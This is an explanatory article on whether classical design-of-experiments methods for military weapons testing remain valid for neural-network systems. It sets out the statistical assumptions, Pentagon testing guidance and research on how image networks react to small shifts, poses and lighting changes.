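# Do classical test design assumptions hold for military systems built on neural networks?

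## What does a classical test design assume about the system under test?

Design of experiments (DOE) is the branch of statistics for choosing which conditions to test, so that a few trials support conclusions about many conditions. Ronald Fisher developed it in the 1920s and 1930s at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, where soil and rainfall varied beyond the experimenter's control. Industry and the armed forces began using it in the 1940s. Telford (2007), in *A Brief Introduction to Design of Experiments*, describes how Besse Day used it during the Second World War to find the cause of bad welds at a US naval shipyard.

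Military testers have good reason to want few trials, because a missile shot is expensive and the weapon has to work in far more conditions than anyone can afford to try. In October 2010 J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), issued a guidance memorandum that made design of experiments (DOE) the expected way to plan US operational trials. *A Comparison Study of Second-Order Screening Designs and Their Extension* (Dougherty, 2013) places the memorandum between the start of a "Science of Test" research effort in 2009 and the opening of a centre for test statistics at the Air Force Institute of Technology in 2012.

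The savings depend on assumptions about how a system behaves in untested conditions. Decades of engineering experience support those assumptions for conventional radars, missiles and chemical detectors. Neural networks are a different kind of system, and the Pentagon now doubts in its own guidance that the assumptions apply to them.

### A missile trial in sixteen shots

The training slides in DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) include a small air-to-ground missile test. The response, which is what testers measure on each run, is miss distance. Testers vary four conditions, called factors: missile variant (new or legacy), range to target (short or long), altitude, and airspeed (0.85 or 0.95, apparently Mach numbers). They set each factor to one of two values, called levels, so the factor space consists of 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A full factorial design runs all of them.

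A factor's main effect is the average response at its high level minus the average at its low level. The eight long-range shots missed by 25.4 on average and the eight short-range shots by 10.2, so the main effect of range is 15.2. Sorting the same sixteen shots by airspeed gives a main effect of 14.3 for airspeed. Each main effect is calculated from all sixteen shots, which is a large part of why a factorial design needs relatively few of them.

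Those two averages are misleading by themselves, though. Sorting the shots by range and airspeed together gives four groups of four, with these mean miss distances:

| | Airspeed 0.85 | Airspeed 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Short range | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Long range | 9.9 | 40.8 |

The missile misses by about ten everywhere except at long range and high speed, where it misses by forty. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. By convention, its size is half the difference between the effect of range at high speed (31.7) and at low speed (−1.4), or 16.6. The analysis in the slides found only these three effects statistically significant, so the trial did not show that the new missile was better or worse than the old one.

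A tester who started at short range and low speed and changed one factor at a time would have missed the problem, because going to long range alone or to high speed alone slightly improves the average. This is the standard argument for factorial designs over the older practice of changing one factor at a time, and it applies well beyond missiles. *Radar Detection Performance Using Design of Experiments* (Cortes and Ahner) revisits a landmark test of surface radars to show how a designed experiment could have served one of that test's objectives.

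### Giving up half the runs

If the budget had covered only eight shots, the testers could have used a fractional factorial design, in this case a half fraction. They would code each factor as +1 at its high level and −1 at its low level (for the variant, +1 for new and −1 for legacy), then test only the eight combinations whose four codes multiply to +1.

Those eight runs cannot separate two of the interactions. In every run, the product of the codes for range and airspeed equals the product of the codes for variant and altitude, so any calculation that estimates one interaction also estimates the other. Statisticians call this aliasing. The eight relevant shots in the slides give 11.1 for the combined effect. The full set of sixteen shows that this is the sum of 16.6 from range with airspeed and −5.5 from variant with altitude. With only eight shots, the tester would still see that range,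 airspeed and some interaction mattered, but would have to decide on other grounds which interaction it was.

Now add a fifth factor, say enemy jamming, off or on. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a half fraction needs 16 runs. One way to build it is to keep the original sixteen combinations and set the jamming code in each to the product of the other four codes. Sixteen runs yield sixteen independent numbers, and they go on the mean, the 5 main effects and the 10 two-factor interactions. A full factorial would also have estimated 10 three-factor interactions, 5 four-factor interactions and the single five-factor interaction. Those sixteen effects have not gone away. Each is now an alias of one of the sixteen estimates:

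- The estimate of the mean also contains the five-factor interaction.
- The estimate of each main effect also contains the interaction of the other four factors.
- The estimate of each two-factor interaction also contains the interaction of the other three factors.

The number that a tester reads as the interaction of range with airspeed is that interaction plus the joint effect of variant, altitude and jamming. The data from the sixteen shots cannot separate the two.

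The jargon for how badly effects overlap is resolution. At resolution V, as in the five-factor design, main effects and two-factor interactions are free of one another. At resolution IV, as in the eight-shot design, main effects are free of two-factor interactions, but two-factor interactions are aliases of each other. Telford tabulates the minimum number of runs for each, and the gap between those numbers and the full factorial widens very quickly:

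| Two-level factors | All combinations | Runs at resolution V | Runs at resolution IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 64 | 16 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 128 | 32 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 256 | 64 |
| 47 | about 141 trillion | 4,096 | 128 |

The last row is a real case. Telford's own study of ballistic missile defence screened 47 factors in a simulation, from radar reaction times to the burnout velocity of interceptors, to find which ones drove the share of incoming threats that the defence stopped. (Another family of small designs, covering arrays, guarantees that combinations of levels appear in the test set without trying to estimate their effects.)

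Two levels per factor can only ever show a straight-line trend. To see a curve, testers need at least three levels, and they fit what is called a response surface. In its common second-order form this is a polynomial:

y = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢᵢxᵢ² + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here y is the response, the x's are the factor settings, and the βs are coefficients that the analyst estimates from the runs. Five continuous factors give 21 coefficients. Running every combination of three levels would take 3⁵ = 243 runs, but a central composite design needs only the sixteen runs above, ten more along the axes and a few at the centre.

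The fitted surface then predicts the response at untested points. Fitting a single model to all the runs also pools the data. In one comparison in the DOT&E slides, this narrowed the confidence intervals by 25 to 50 per cent compared with averaging each condition separately.

### Smoothness

Prediction between test points requires smoothness, the assumption that the response changes gradually as a continuous factor changes. For the simplest kind of prediction, a straight line between two neighbouring test points, the assumption has an exact form. Let h be the spacing between the points, and suppose the second derivative of the true response, which measures how sharply the curve bends, never exceeds M in size between them. At a distance s from one of the points the line is wrong by at most M s(h − s)/2. That expression is largest halfway along, so the error is nowhere more than

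M h²/8.

Smoothness reduces the number of test points needed along each factor, because halving the spacing between points cuts the worst possible error to a quarter. At long range, the missile's average miss is 9.9 at airspeed 0.85 and 40.8 at 0.95, so a straight line predicts 25.4 at 0.90. If engineers could guarantee that M is no more than 4,000 in these units, the line would be off by at most 5, not counting random scatter in the shots. One extra test at 0.90 would cut that limit to 1.25.

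The tester has to get M from physics, earlier trials, or a denser set of tests, because two test points don't show how the curve bends between them. Telford points out that two-level designs need only a weaker assumption, that the response keeps rising or keeps falling (or nearly so) across the interval. That is enough to identify which factors matter, but not to predict the response at 0.90.

The bound does not apply if the response jumps, because no finite M exists. If the response jumps by J between two test points, the interpolating line is continuous and so must be wrong by J/2 or more on at least one side of the jump. If the missile kept missing by about 10 up to an airspeed of 0.94 and then abruptly began missing by 40, the prediction at 0.90 would be off by 15. Placing the test points closer together narrows the range in which the error occurs but does not make the error smaller.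 A very steep slope is nearly as bad in practice. If the response changes by J over a width w, M is of the order of J/w², and the bound is of little use until the test spacing is comparable to w.

The bound also applies only between tested points. DOT&E's case study of the Joint Chemical Agent Detector, a device that US forces use to warn of chemical weapons, gives an expected operating range of −32 °C to 49 °C, but the test chamber could not go below 5 °C. The testers recorded this as a limitation. Assuming that the response curves gently between 5 °C and 49 °C does not bound the response at −32 °C.

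Physical systems don't always respond smoothly either, but classical test design can handle sharp changes as long as testers know roughly where to look for them. Dougherty's dissertation was motivated largely by how often aerodynamic systems respond nonlinearly, and the best-known example is near the speed of sound. As an aircraft or missile approaches Mach 1, shock waves form on it, drag climbs steeply and the controls may respond differently. Theory predicts where this will happen. The standard correction for compressibility at subsonic speeds multiplies pressures on a wing by 1/√(1 − Ma²), where Ma is the Mach number. The factor is 1.15 at Mach 0.5, 2.3 at Mach 0.9 and infinite at Mach 1, so testers can see from the formula where it stops working. Before any flight, they can plan to concentrate test points in that region, or to fit one surface below it and another above. Similarly, a radar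 loses a low-flying target quite suddenly at the radar horizon, but testers can calculate that distance from the heights of the antenna and the target.

### Effect sparsity and effect hierarchy

Smoothness concerns how the response changes as a factor varies. The other two assumptions concern the number and size of effects, and they apply equally to factors with no intermediate values, such as missile variant.

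Effect sparsity is the assumption that only a few of the possible effects are large. Box and Meyer named it in *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs* (1985), where they postulated that a small proportion of effects are "active" and the rest "inert", and they developed the statistical analysis further in a 1986 paper. The assumption reduces the number of runs needed per factor. Box and Meyer show that the sixteen-run, five-factor design contains a full factorial in any four of its factors. If one factor is inert, the tester can ignore it and still have a full factorial in the other four, without having to guess beforehand which one to drop. Sixteen runs can also screen eight factors if no more than three are active, or fifteen factors if no more than two are.

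Sparsity can also substitute for repeated runs. The five-factor design uses all sixteen of its results to estimate effects, leaving none to measure random scatter. But if most of the effects are inert, their estimates reflect only scatter, and the analyst can judge the few large estimates against them.

Effect hierarchy is the assumption that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which in turn tend to be larger than interactions of three or more factors. When a test can estimate only the sum of the range-airspeed interaction and the variant-altitude-jamming interaction, this assumption lets the tester attribute the whole sum to range and airspeed. It allows the five-factor trial to use 16 shots instead of 32.

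Smoothness gives a mathematical reason to expect hierarchy. Telford describes the polynomials of DOE as Taylor approximations to an unknown true function. In a Taylor expansion, a main effect scales with the width of the range over which the factors vary, a two-factor interaction with its square and a three-factor interaction with its cube. Halving all the ranges reduces main effects to about a half, two-factor interactions to a quarter and three-factor interactions to an eighth. For a smooth system over small enough ranges, higher-order interactions are therefore small relative to any nonzero main effect. A factory engineer making small changes around a process's normal settings can use this argument, but a military tester usually can't, because the test needs to cover everything from short range by day to long range at night under jamming. The tester has to rely on experience instead.

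### How good is the evidence?

Box and Meyer's main example is a welding experiment by the National Railway Corporation of Japan, which tested nine factors in sixteen runs. Only two factors, the drying period and the welded material, clearly affected the strength of the weld. The planners had judged four of the 36 possible two-factor interactions likely and assumed the rest were negligible. Box and Meyer were uneasy about this practice because an investigator who needs an experiment to find the important main effects can hardly know in advance which interactions matter.

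One estimate, based on published fractional factorial experiments, is that between 15 and 45 per cent of effects are active. That range is wide, and at its upper end active effects are not very sparse. The estimate is also somewhat circular, because a fractional design mixes higher-order interactions into its estimates of other effects and so cannot show that those interactions are small.

*Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, 2006) avoided that problem by collecting only full factorials. Its sample was 46 published two-level experiments with 113 measured responses, from fields such as chemistry, materials, manufacturing and mechanical engineering. About 41 per cent of main effects were active, compared with about 11 per cent of two-factor interactions. Interactions were much more likely to be active when both factors had active main effects. Three-factor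 interactions were rarer still, though more common than the literature on test design had suggested.

So hierarchy holds well on average, while sparsity holds much better for interactions than for main effects. Individual systems can differ considerably from the average. One experiment in the collection measured drag in a disengaged clutch under all 128 combinations of seven factors. Of the 127 effects, 21 were active: five of the seven main effects, nine of the 21 two-factor interactions and seven of the 35 three-factor interactions. In a five-factor half fraction, active three-factor interactions like these would have been mistaken for two-factor interactions.

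This evidence is limited in two ways that matter here. The experimenters knew a good deal about their systems when they chose factors and ranges, and most studied only three or four factors, so the regularities partly reflect what engineers already knew about clutches and welds. Every factor also had only two levels, so the data provide no evidence about smoothness.

### What a neural network is

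A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes the outcome to the next layer. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that, in machine learning in general, a model learns a procedure from a large number of examples, with corrective feedback when its output is wrong. The weights and similar adjustable values are the model's parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, most without a straightforward meaning, whereas a second-order response surface in five factors has 21 coefficients.

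Military systems use such networks for two broad jobs, perception and control. A perception network identifies what is there in data from a camera, an infrared sensor, a radar or a sonar, for instance by marking the vehicles in drone video. Developers usually train it on images labelled by people. A control network turns measurements such as speed, attitude and the position of an opponent into commands to a vehicle or weapon. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network makes long sequences of choices in a simulator and receives feedback on how well they served a goal. The US Air Force has flown networks of this sort in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter.

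Most networks are continuous functions of their inputs, so their internal scores do not jump. The scores can still change very steeply, which makes M very large, and a system that uses a threshold to turn a score into "target" or "no target" has an output that does jump. The tester also controls only some of what determines the network's input. If the tester sets range, altitude, lighting and perhaps two other factors, the network still receives an image of perhaps a million pixels, which also depend on the texture of the ground, the angle of a shadow and the paint on the truck. Two runs at identical factor settings can therefore give the network quite different inputs, and a classical design treats any resulting difference in the response as random noise.

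## What do defence testers say about using these designs on neural networks?

The Pentagon's testers have given conflicting advice about design of experiments (DOE). In February 2025, the office that writes guidance on developmental testing, which is done while a system is still being built, warned that DOE makes systems built on machine learning look more predictable than they are. In September 2025, the same office recommended DOE for autonomous systems, many of which rely on machine learning. These positions are partly compatible, because DOE can be good at measuring average-case performance and poor at finding the worst case. But the advice still conflicts on how much a tester may claim about conditions that nobody tested.

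### The argument about coverage

Before the February warning, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) raised a broader objection in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the Pentagon's developmental testers. They wrote it at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs three federally funded research centres.

Defence testers start from what they call the state space: every combination of current inputs, memory contents, mission contexts and possible actions. This is larger than the factor space because an autonomous machine keeps a record of what it has seen. Two drones that meet the same truck at the same range may act differently if one passed a similar truck a minute earlier. Sparrow and colleagues argue that the state space is too large to test exhaustively and too complex and nonlinear for traditional statistical methods such as DOE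 to guarantee adequate coverage.

Two years earlier, the Pentagon's operational testers had promised roughly the opposite. A slide in DOT&E's *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016) credits DOE with ensuring "adequate coverage of the operational envelope". This is true in the sense that a factorial design spreads its runs across the conditions. But sixteen missile shots cover a continuous range of speeds and altitudes only if a fitted model can predict the response at the untested points. If the response is too irregular for any such model, the shots provide information only about the sixteen conditions tested.

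Testers usually fall back on random sampling when a space is too large to test in full, but Sparrow and colleagues reject that as well. If a system fails in a share p of its missions, the chance of seeing no failure in n randomly drawn missions is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence therefore needs about three million missions without a failure. The armed forces do field explosive devices with limits that low, but they establish them by analysis because nobody could run that many tests. Sparrow and colleagues would object even if testers could run enough missions, because the calculation works only if the tester draws missions in the proportions the system will meet in service. They think those proportions are likely to be unknown for autonomous systems, even with no enemy trying to change them.

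Unknown mission proportions are less of a problem for DOE than for random sampling. Suppose a network detects 95 per cent of vehicles in desert and 60 per cent in forest. Its overall rate is 88 per cent if four in five missions are in desert, and 67 per cent if four in five are in forest. A designed experiment estimates the two rates separately, so a planner can combine them in whatever proportions a campaign requires. This works only for factors the tester included in the design. Forest images also vary in leaf cover, shadow and camouflage, so the 60 per cent is an average over whatever mixture the test range supplied.

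Sparrow and colleagues expected ordinary testing to still work for simple decision-making machines, such as an anti-lock brake that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. They expected the difficulty to grow as machines took in more sensor inputs and controlled more actions, and a network that reads a million pixels takes in far more than a brake does.

They also doubted that testers could learn enough from outcomes alone. After a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian, but before investigators had reported, Sparrow and colleagues listed several possible causes: the car might have mistaken the pedestrian for a harmless object such as a plastic bag, misjudged the pedestrian's position, predicted that the pedestrian would be clear of the road in time, or recognised the hazard and left the response to the human driver. A trial that recorded only whether the car stopped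 could not distinguish between these causes. This is a problem for DOE because each cause may depend on different factors, and a single response surface would have to describe their combined effect.

Machines that share a design and training are likely to share failure modes, so testing twenty drones that run the same network does not amount to twenty independent tests of its weaknesses. The drones may also all fail at once in combat.

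### The argument about the gaps between test points

In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense's developmental test office turned this general worry into a specific argument about DOE. It exempted programs that follow rules written by people, which it regards as ordinary software, and concentrated on machine learning. The argument runs as follows:

1. DOE tests a limited number of points and interpolates the response between them.
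2. Interpolation assumes that the response is continuous, and that the analyst can bound the error from the variance observed at the test points.
3. Machine-learning models do not always give smooth and bounded responses over typical ranges of input.
4. DOE therefore tends to overestimate how predictable a learned system is, and fails to identify its worst behaviour.

The office accepted that physical systems also change sharply, but at points engineers know about, such as Mach 1. In its other example, two-way voice communication, usability drops sharply as end-to-end delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most uses of machine learning, the office wrote, no physical or empirical theory predicts where such thresholds lie.

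The office added that the boundaries of acceptable performance may be scattered throughout the factor space instead of lying around its edge. That undermines the usual way of stating an operating envelope. A pilot can remember a maximum altitude and a range of cruising speeds, but not several hundred small failure regions within those limits. It treats finding these regions and describing them concisely to operators as new problems for testers.

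Brittleness, a sharp change in output after a very small change in input, also makes tests hard to repeat. If the network fails on one pass and succeeds on the next at the same factor settings, testers may never recreate the input that caused the failure.

In an invented example, a tester wants to know how the direction of the sun affects a network that detects vehicles. The factor is the angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight, and the tester shows the network 100 vehicles at each of 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and 180°. Suppose the network detects 95 per cent of vehicles at every angle except between 60° and 66°, where it detects 10 per cent.

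All five results will come out near 95 per cent, with chance scatter of about two percentage points. The analyst fits a straight line and calculates the standard 95 per cent prediction interval for a new result at angle x:

ŷ(x) ± t s √(1 + h(x))

Here ŷ(x) is the height of the line, t is a constant from statistical tables, s is the scatter of the five results about the line, and h(x) depends only on where the test points are. At 63° the interval extends about eight points either side of 95, but the true figure is 10. If the tester used 10,000 vehicles at each angle, the interval would shrink to less than one point either side, but its centre would still be 85 points too high. The office's complaint is that the formula uses scatter at the tested angles to calculate confidence about the untested ones.

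The estimate is much more accurate as an average. If all angles are equally common, the network detects 92.2 per cent of vehicles overall, so an estimate of 95 per cent is less than three percentage points too high. A planner deciding how many drones to send could tolerate that error, but an enemy who learned about the blind angle could exploit it every time.

The office makes much the same distinction. It accepts that traditional DOE might characterise average performance, but it wants worst-case performance tested by sequential red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures and use each result to choose the next test. It also notes that a system that keeps learning in service will need new tests of both.

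### How a defender of DOE can reply

A main effect in DOE is a difference between two averages, so it is partly right to reply that DOE was always meant to describe average behaviour and shouldn't be blamed for missing rare failures. But DOE can also find worst cases. The missile trial showed that the weapon missed badly at long range and high speed. DOE can find a failure region like this when it is broad enough to contain some of the test points, while the February argument applies to narrow regions.

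Competent analysts also check the fitted line. They can repeat runs to tell chance scatter from a poor fit, and hold back some tests to check the model's predictions at new points. These checks catch a curve that the model has missed across much of the range. They are much less likely to catch the blind angle, because it takes up only one-thirtieth of the range. Twenty extra tests at random angles would miss it about half the time.

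Another reply is that modern designs do not need the simple polynomials of the classical textbook. A space-filling design spreads its points through the interior of the factor space, and the analyst can fit a Gaussian process, a flexible surrogate model that lets the data determine the shape of the surface. This frees the tester from assuming a straight line or a parabola. It does not free the tester from assuming smoothness. In a common version, the model takes the correlation between responses at two points a distance d apart to be

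exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the distance over which the response stays similar. A short ℓ makes the model properly uncertain between test points, and a long ℓ makes it confident. The analyst usually estimates ℓ from the test results, and five results near 95 per cent give no reason to choose a short one.

A more serious weakness in the office's argument is that it conflates two kinds of smoothness. Brittleness concerns how the network's output changes as its input changes, pixel by pixel. DOE interpolates the share of vehicles detected as range or sun angle changes. That share is an average over many images, so it can change gradually even when individual decisions do not. A network might detect 80 vehicles in 100 at 2 km and 70 in 100 at 3 km. Even if no one could predict which ten more it would miss, a straight line could still predict the rate at 2.5 km well. The office infers failures between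 the points of a test plan from sensitivity to changes in model inputs, without showing that one leads to the other. It may well do so, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

The office also lists covering arrays among the techniques that may fall short. These arrays involve no interpolation, so the argument as stated does not apply to them. They would still miss the blind angle if none of the chosen levels lay between 60° and 66°.

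### The September guidebook

Seven months later the office published a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It covers machines that act physically without continuous human control, whether they run on hand-written rules or machine learning. Its tone on DOE is very different from that of the earlier volume.

In this volume the office names three methods that apply to every autonomous system: an end-to-end test process, modelling and simulation, and "scientific test and analysis techniques", the Pentagon's term for hypothesis-driven testing with statistical planning and analysis, which includes DOE. The office notes that defence regulations already require these techniques. It says DOE gets the most information from each test and helps testers explore a vast operational space efficiently. It calls test adequacy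 and coverage the most important challenge that the techniques can address, although Sparrow and colleagues thought DOE could not guarantee coverage.

Under the heading of costs, limitations and assumptions, the office mentions only that the techniques take time and money to plan and require statistical expertise. It does not mention the assumption of a continuous response, which was central to its criticism in February.

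Elsewhere in the September volume, the office is more cautious. It warns that "black box" components, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, may leave testers with unknown performance in untested situations and a poor understanding of the operating envelope. The ten methods it then recommends for such components do not include scientific test and analysis techniques. This omission does not show that the office has withdrawn its support for those techniques, because the list also omits automatic domain randomisation, a way of generating varied test scenarios by computer, which the office recommends for black boxes later in the same volume.

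The office's advice on comprehensive testing is harder to reconcile. In its discussion of coverage, the office writes that a learned component requires comprehensive testing of the whole system because there may be no underlying physics model to predict the component's outputs. But in its discussion of methods, it writes that an autonomous machine can interact with the world in too many ways for comprehensive system testing to be possible.

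### Do the two guidebooks contradict each other?

The office's September advice and the February guidebook are closer on practical method than their language suggests. The office describes a cycle of testing rather than one fixed design followed by one analysis. The cycle begins with large batches of cheap tests on single components, such as a target detector and its camera. Testers use the results to choose conditions for slower and more realistic trials. If those trials contradict the earlier results, testers look for the flaw in their simulation, correct it and repeat the cycle. The guidebook also calls for sequential testing, though mainly to find failures. A test team can use both a designed experiment to measure average performance and a search to find the worst case.

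Even so, the September cycle relies on the assumption that the office questioned in February. The office tells testers to use the cheap batches to reduce the number of conditions for later tests, reasoning that a test the system will certainly fail or easily pass provides little evidence. That is sensible for a radar, but when a network has narrow failure regions, testers are often inferring from neighbouring tests that it will easily pass. In the invented example, a tester who saw results of 95 per cent at 45° and 90° would have good reason to drop the angles in between, including the blind ones.

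The guidebooks mostly address different questions, but they conflict over coverage. The February guidebook's position is logically stronger, because no statistical method can detect a failure that leaves no trace in the data. The September guidebook's account of DOE includes no warning about this. How much harm the omission does depends on whether real networks have many narrow failure regions, and the office offers no measurements in either discussion of DOE.

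### What operational testers told the National Academies

DOT&E's 2010 memorandum made DOE standard in operational trials. The office reported in 2013 that it had helped in 2011 to fund a four-year research consortium in test science at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the Naval Postgraduate School, Arizona State University and Virginia Tech. The September guidebook directs testers who need statistical help to a centre that the Air Force Institute of Technology still runs.

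The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) records a DOT&E official's comments to a committee studying how the US Air Force and Space Force test AI. The official acknowledged that the office's "tried-and-true" test designs were insufficient for fully testing AI-enabled systems, and that it had no equally proven replacements yet. The official also said that the Pentagon had few if any operational uses of AI to learn from and almost no historical studies of military AI testing. Calling the old designs insufficient is a milder criticism than calling them misleading.

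The committee itself was harsher, concluding that test processes which had served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years fail when testers apply them to AI. It was judging the whole test process, particularly the clear division between developmental and operational testing, rather than DOE as such. The committee recommended new test designs that keep the core engineering principles of the old ones and add best practices from universities, industry and other government testers.

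Some of the committee's evidence also bears on whether DOE is still worth using, given its assumptions. After working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse imagery, one developer built an evaluation system that cut the time needed to assess a model from months to hours. When a tester can score a network on a large store of labelled images that quickly, there is much less reason to choose sixteen conditions and interpolate between them. But the committee found that such tools were heavily biased towards computer vision, checked models in isolation and did not yet fully address what happens once a network is part of a larger system. At that stage the tester still has to pay for flights and missile shots, and still has to draw many conclusions from few runs.

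Retraining adds to the expense, because developers update networks as conditions change and each update may alter the response surface estimated in the last trial. The committee agreed with DOT&E that systems with safety-critical or lethal functions need a new operational test, possibly in simulation, before any substantive update enters service. It expected the amount of testing to depend on how much had changed. That is a reasonable rule for budgeting, but a small change in the weights can still cause a large change in behaviour on some inputs.

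### Little public evidence

Testers could check the February criticism by running a designed experiment on a military network, using the fitted model to predict performance at several hundred untested conditions chosen at random, and then testing those conditions. If 300 checks produced no bad misses, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the fitted model goes badly wrong in less than 1 per cent of the space. A handful of very bad misses would confirm the February warning for that system. The office cites no such trial in arguing against DOE in February or for it in September, and Sparrow and colleagues argued from the general character of autonomous software. In 2026 the Pentagon decided to end its public reports on weapons testing, so outsiders are now less likely to learn the result if testers do run such a trial.

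## Does a perception network's performance change smoothly with operating conditions?

The Pentagon's February 2025 warning about intermittent failures between tested conditions is based on how sharply a network can react to tiny changes in its input. Researchers have studied these sharp reactions since at least 2013, mostly on photographs. They have also measured how average performance falls as fog, blur or noise gets worse, and got very different results.

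A scene here means everything that a test leaves to chance, such as the particular truck, its paint, the ground and the shadows. The function f(s, x) is 1 if the network detects the target in scene s under condition x, and 0 if it misses. For a single scene, f can only stay constant or jump, so it is not strictly smooth if the condition makes any difference. In practice, how often f jumps is what matters. If a network detects a truck at every range up to 3 km and at none beyond, f jumps once, which is manageable for a tester. A network that loses and regains the truck every few metres is much harder to test.

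A designed experiment estimates the detection rate p(x), the average of f(s, x) over many scenes, which can change gradually even when f jumps.

### Small changes to a single image

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss showed six networks two copies of each of 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. The copies differed by a one-pixel transformation, usually a shift. All six were convolutional networks, which slide the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so many engineers had assumed a shift would make no difference. Azulay and Weiss chose the shift in advance, rather than searching for a harmful one, and counted how often the network's top label changed.

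Moving a shrunken photograph by one pixel on a black background changed the network's label up to 30 per cent of the time. Moving the window that cropped the photograph changed the label 5 to 14 per cent of the time. The cropping result is the better guide to a real camera, which does not surround small pictures with black, but the rate is still high. If each pixel covers 10 cm of ground, a truck that rolls forward 10 cm shifts by one pixel in the image.

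The cause is partly that some layers keep only every second value to save computation. For example, a detector for the corner of a windscreen might respond only when the corner is exactly at its centre. If the layer keeps only even-numbered positions, the detector registers a corner at pixel 100 but misses the same corner at pixel 101. In one of the six networks, the repeated skipping adds up to a step of 60 pixels, so Azulay and Weiss expected the output to be exactly unaffected by only one in 60² = 3,600 possible shifts. Training on shifted copies of photographs did not solve the problem, because it helped mainly with images that closely resembled the training set.

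Viewpoint and lighting, unlike one-pixel shifts, are ordinary test factors. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used 3D models of 30 objects, including school buses, fire trucks and traffic lights, to generate images in any position and orientation. A standard network, Inception-v3, recognised 83 per cent of images in ordinary upright views. For the median object, it recognised only 3 per cent of images in random poses. Many of those poses put a vehicle on its roof or nose, and others put it far from the camera, so the 3 per cent figure is less alarming than it first appears.

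Alcorn and colleagues also started from poses that the network got right and changed one angle at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees, depending on the axis. A 5.4 per cent change in the object's apparent area was also enough. These numbers probably overstate the problem for a truck driving along a road, because the starting poses were random and the network was right only in small parts of the space of possible poses.

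Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, answered the objection about strange poses by testing networks only within the ranges of camera and lighting settings used in training. They trained the networks on about half a million generated images, with settings drawn evenly from fixed ranges. They then took images that a network had classified correctly and searched nearby settings for an error. For ResNet18, moving the camera produced an error in 71 per cent of cases, and the average move was only 1.83 per cent of the available range. Changing the light produced an error in 42 per cent of cases, with an average change of 6.52 per cent. Three transformers, a newer type of network, did worse, with camera moves producing errors in about 85 or 86 per cent of cases.

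This was a search for the worst nearby view, so it does not measure how likely a random small movement is to cause an error. ResNet18 was also right only about three-quarters of the time at the start, so there were always misclassified views nearby. Madan and colleagues also plotted the errors against camera position, direction and field of view and found no clear pattern, which may interest a tester more. A response surface fitted to those factors would have been nearly flat. It would have described average accuracy reasonably well but not helped predict any particular error.

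### Newer networks

The effect has shrunk in image classifiers but not disappeared. Shifman and Weiss (*Lost in Translation*, 2024) repeated the cropping test on more recent networks and found that a random one-pixel shift changed the label 1 to 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 14 per cent in the earlier work. The comparison is rough because the cropping procedures were not identical.

The worst shift for each image changed the label much more often than a random one. For DINOv2, the most accurate network in the study, a random one-pixel shift changed the label 2.4 per cent of the time, but 6.5 per cent of images changed label under at least one such shift. With nine-pixel shifts, the figures were 4.1 and 15.8 per cent.

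Shifman and Weiss also found a fix, which scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the camera moves slightly, the same crop usually scores highest, so the network receives the same pixels and gives the same answer. With DINOv2, this cut the worst-case figure for one-pixel shifts from 6.5 to 1.3 per cent and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. The fix works because engineers know exactly how a shift changes an image. They have no equally simple description of how a different viewing angle or a shadow across the bonnet changes it.

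Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels. Across all the shifts, about 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 7 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's changed. At least one shift changed the answer for 19 per cent of images with GPT-4o and 17 per cent with Gemini. In one case, a two-pixel shift changed a smaller model's answer from "yes" to "no" on whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. The model's probability for its answer varied widely as the image moved, so the flip was not just a small change in a borderline case.

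In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen3-VL family, which is newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They got a similar figure, with small shifts changing 6.2 per cent of the two-billion-parameter model's answers. Larger versions were more accurate but no more stable. At least one of the changes tested, which also included rotations and pasted text, altered the answer for 38 per cent of images with the two-billion-parameter model, 48 per cent with the four-billion one and 40 per cent with the eight-billion one. The same pattern appeared in two other model families, so scale alone may not solve the problem.

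Engineers who run object detectors on video use the term "detector flicker" for when a detector finds an object in one frame and misses it in the next because of blur, a change in light or a partial obstruction. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects on small computers, compensates by keeping a confirmed object on its list for up to two missed frames. If a detector missed one frame in ten at random, it would miss three in a row only once in a thousand, so a complete system can respond much more smoothly than the network inside it. This calculation is optimistic, because whatever caused one miss often persists into the next frame.

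### Why an average can be smooth anyway

Suppose a network detects each truck out to some range and loses it beyond that. The range differs between scenes, because some trucks stand out more than others. Let these thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 km and a standard deviation of 0.5 km. Every scene then has an abrupt jump, but the detection rate at range r is

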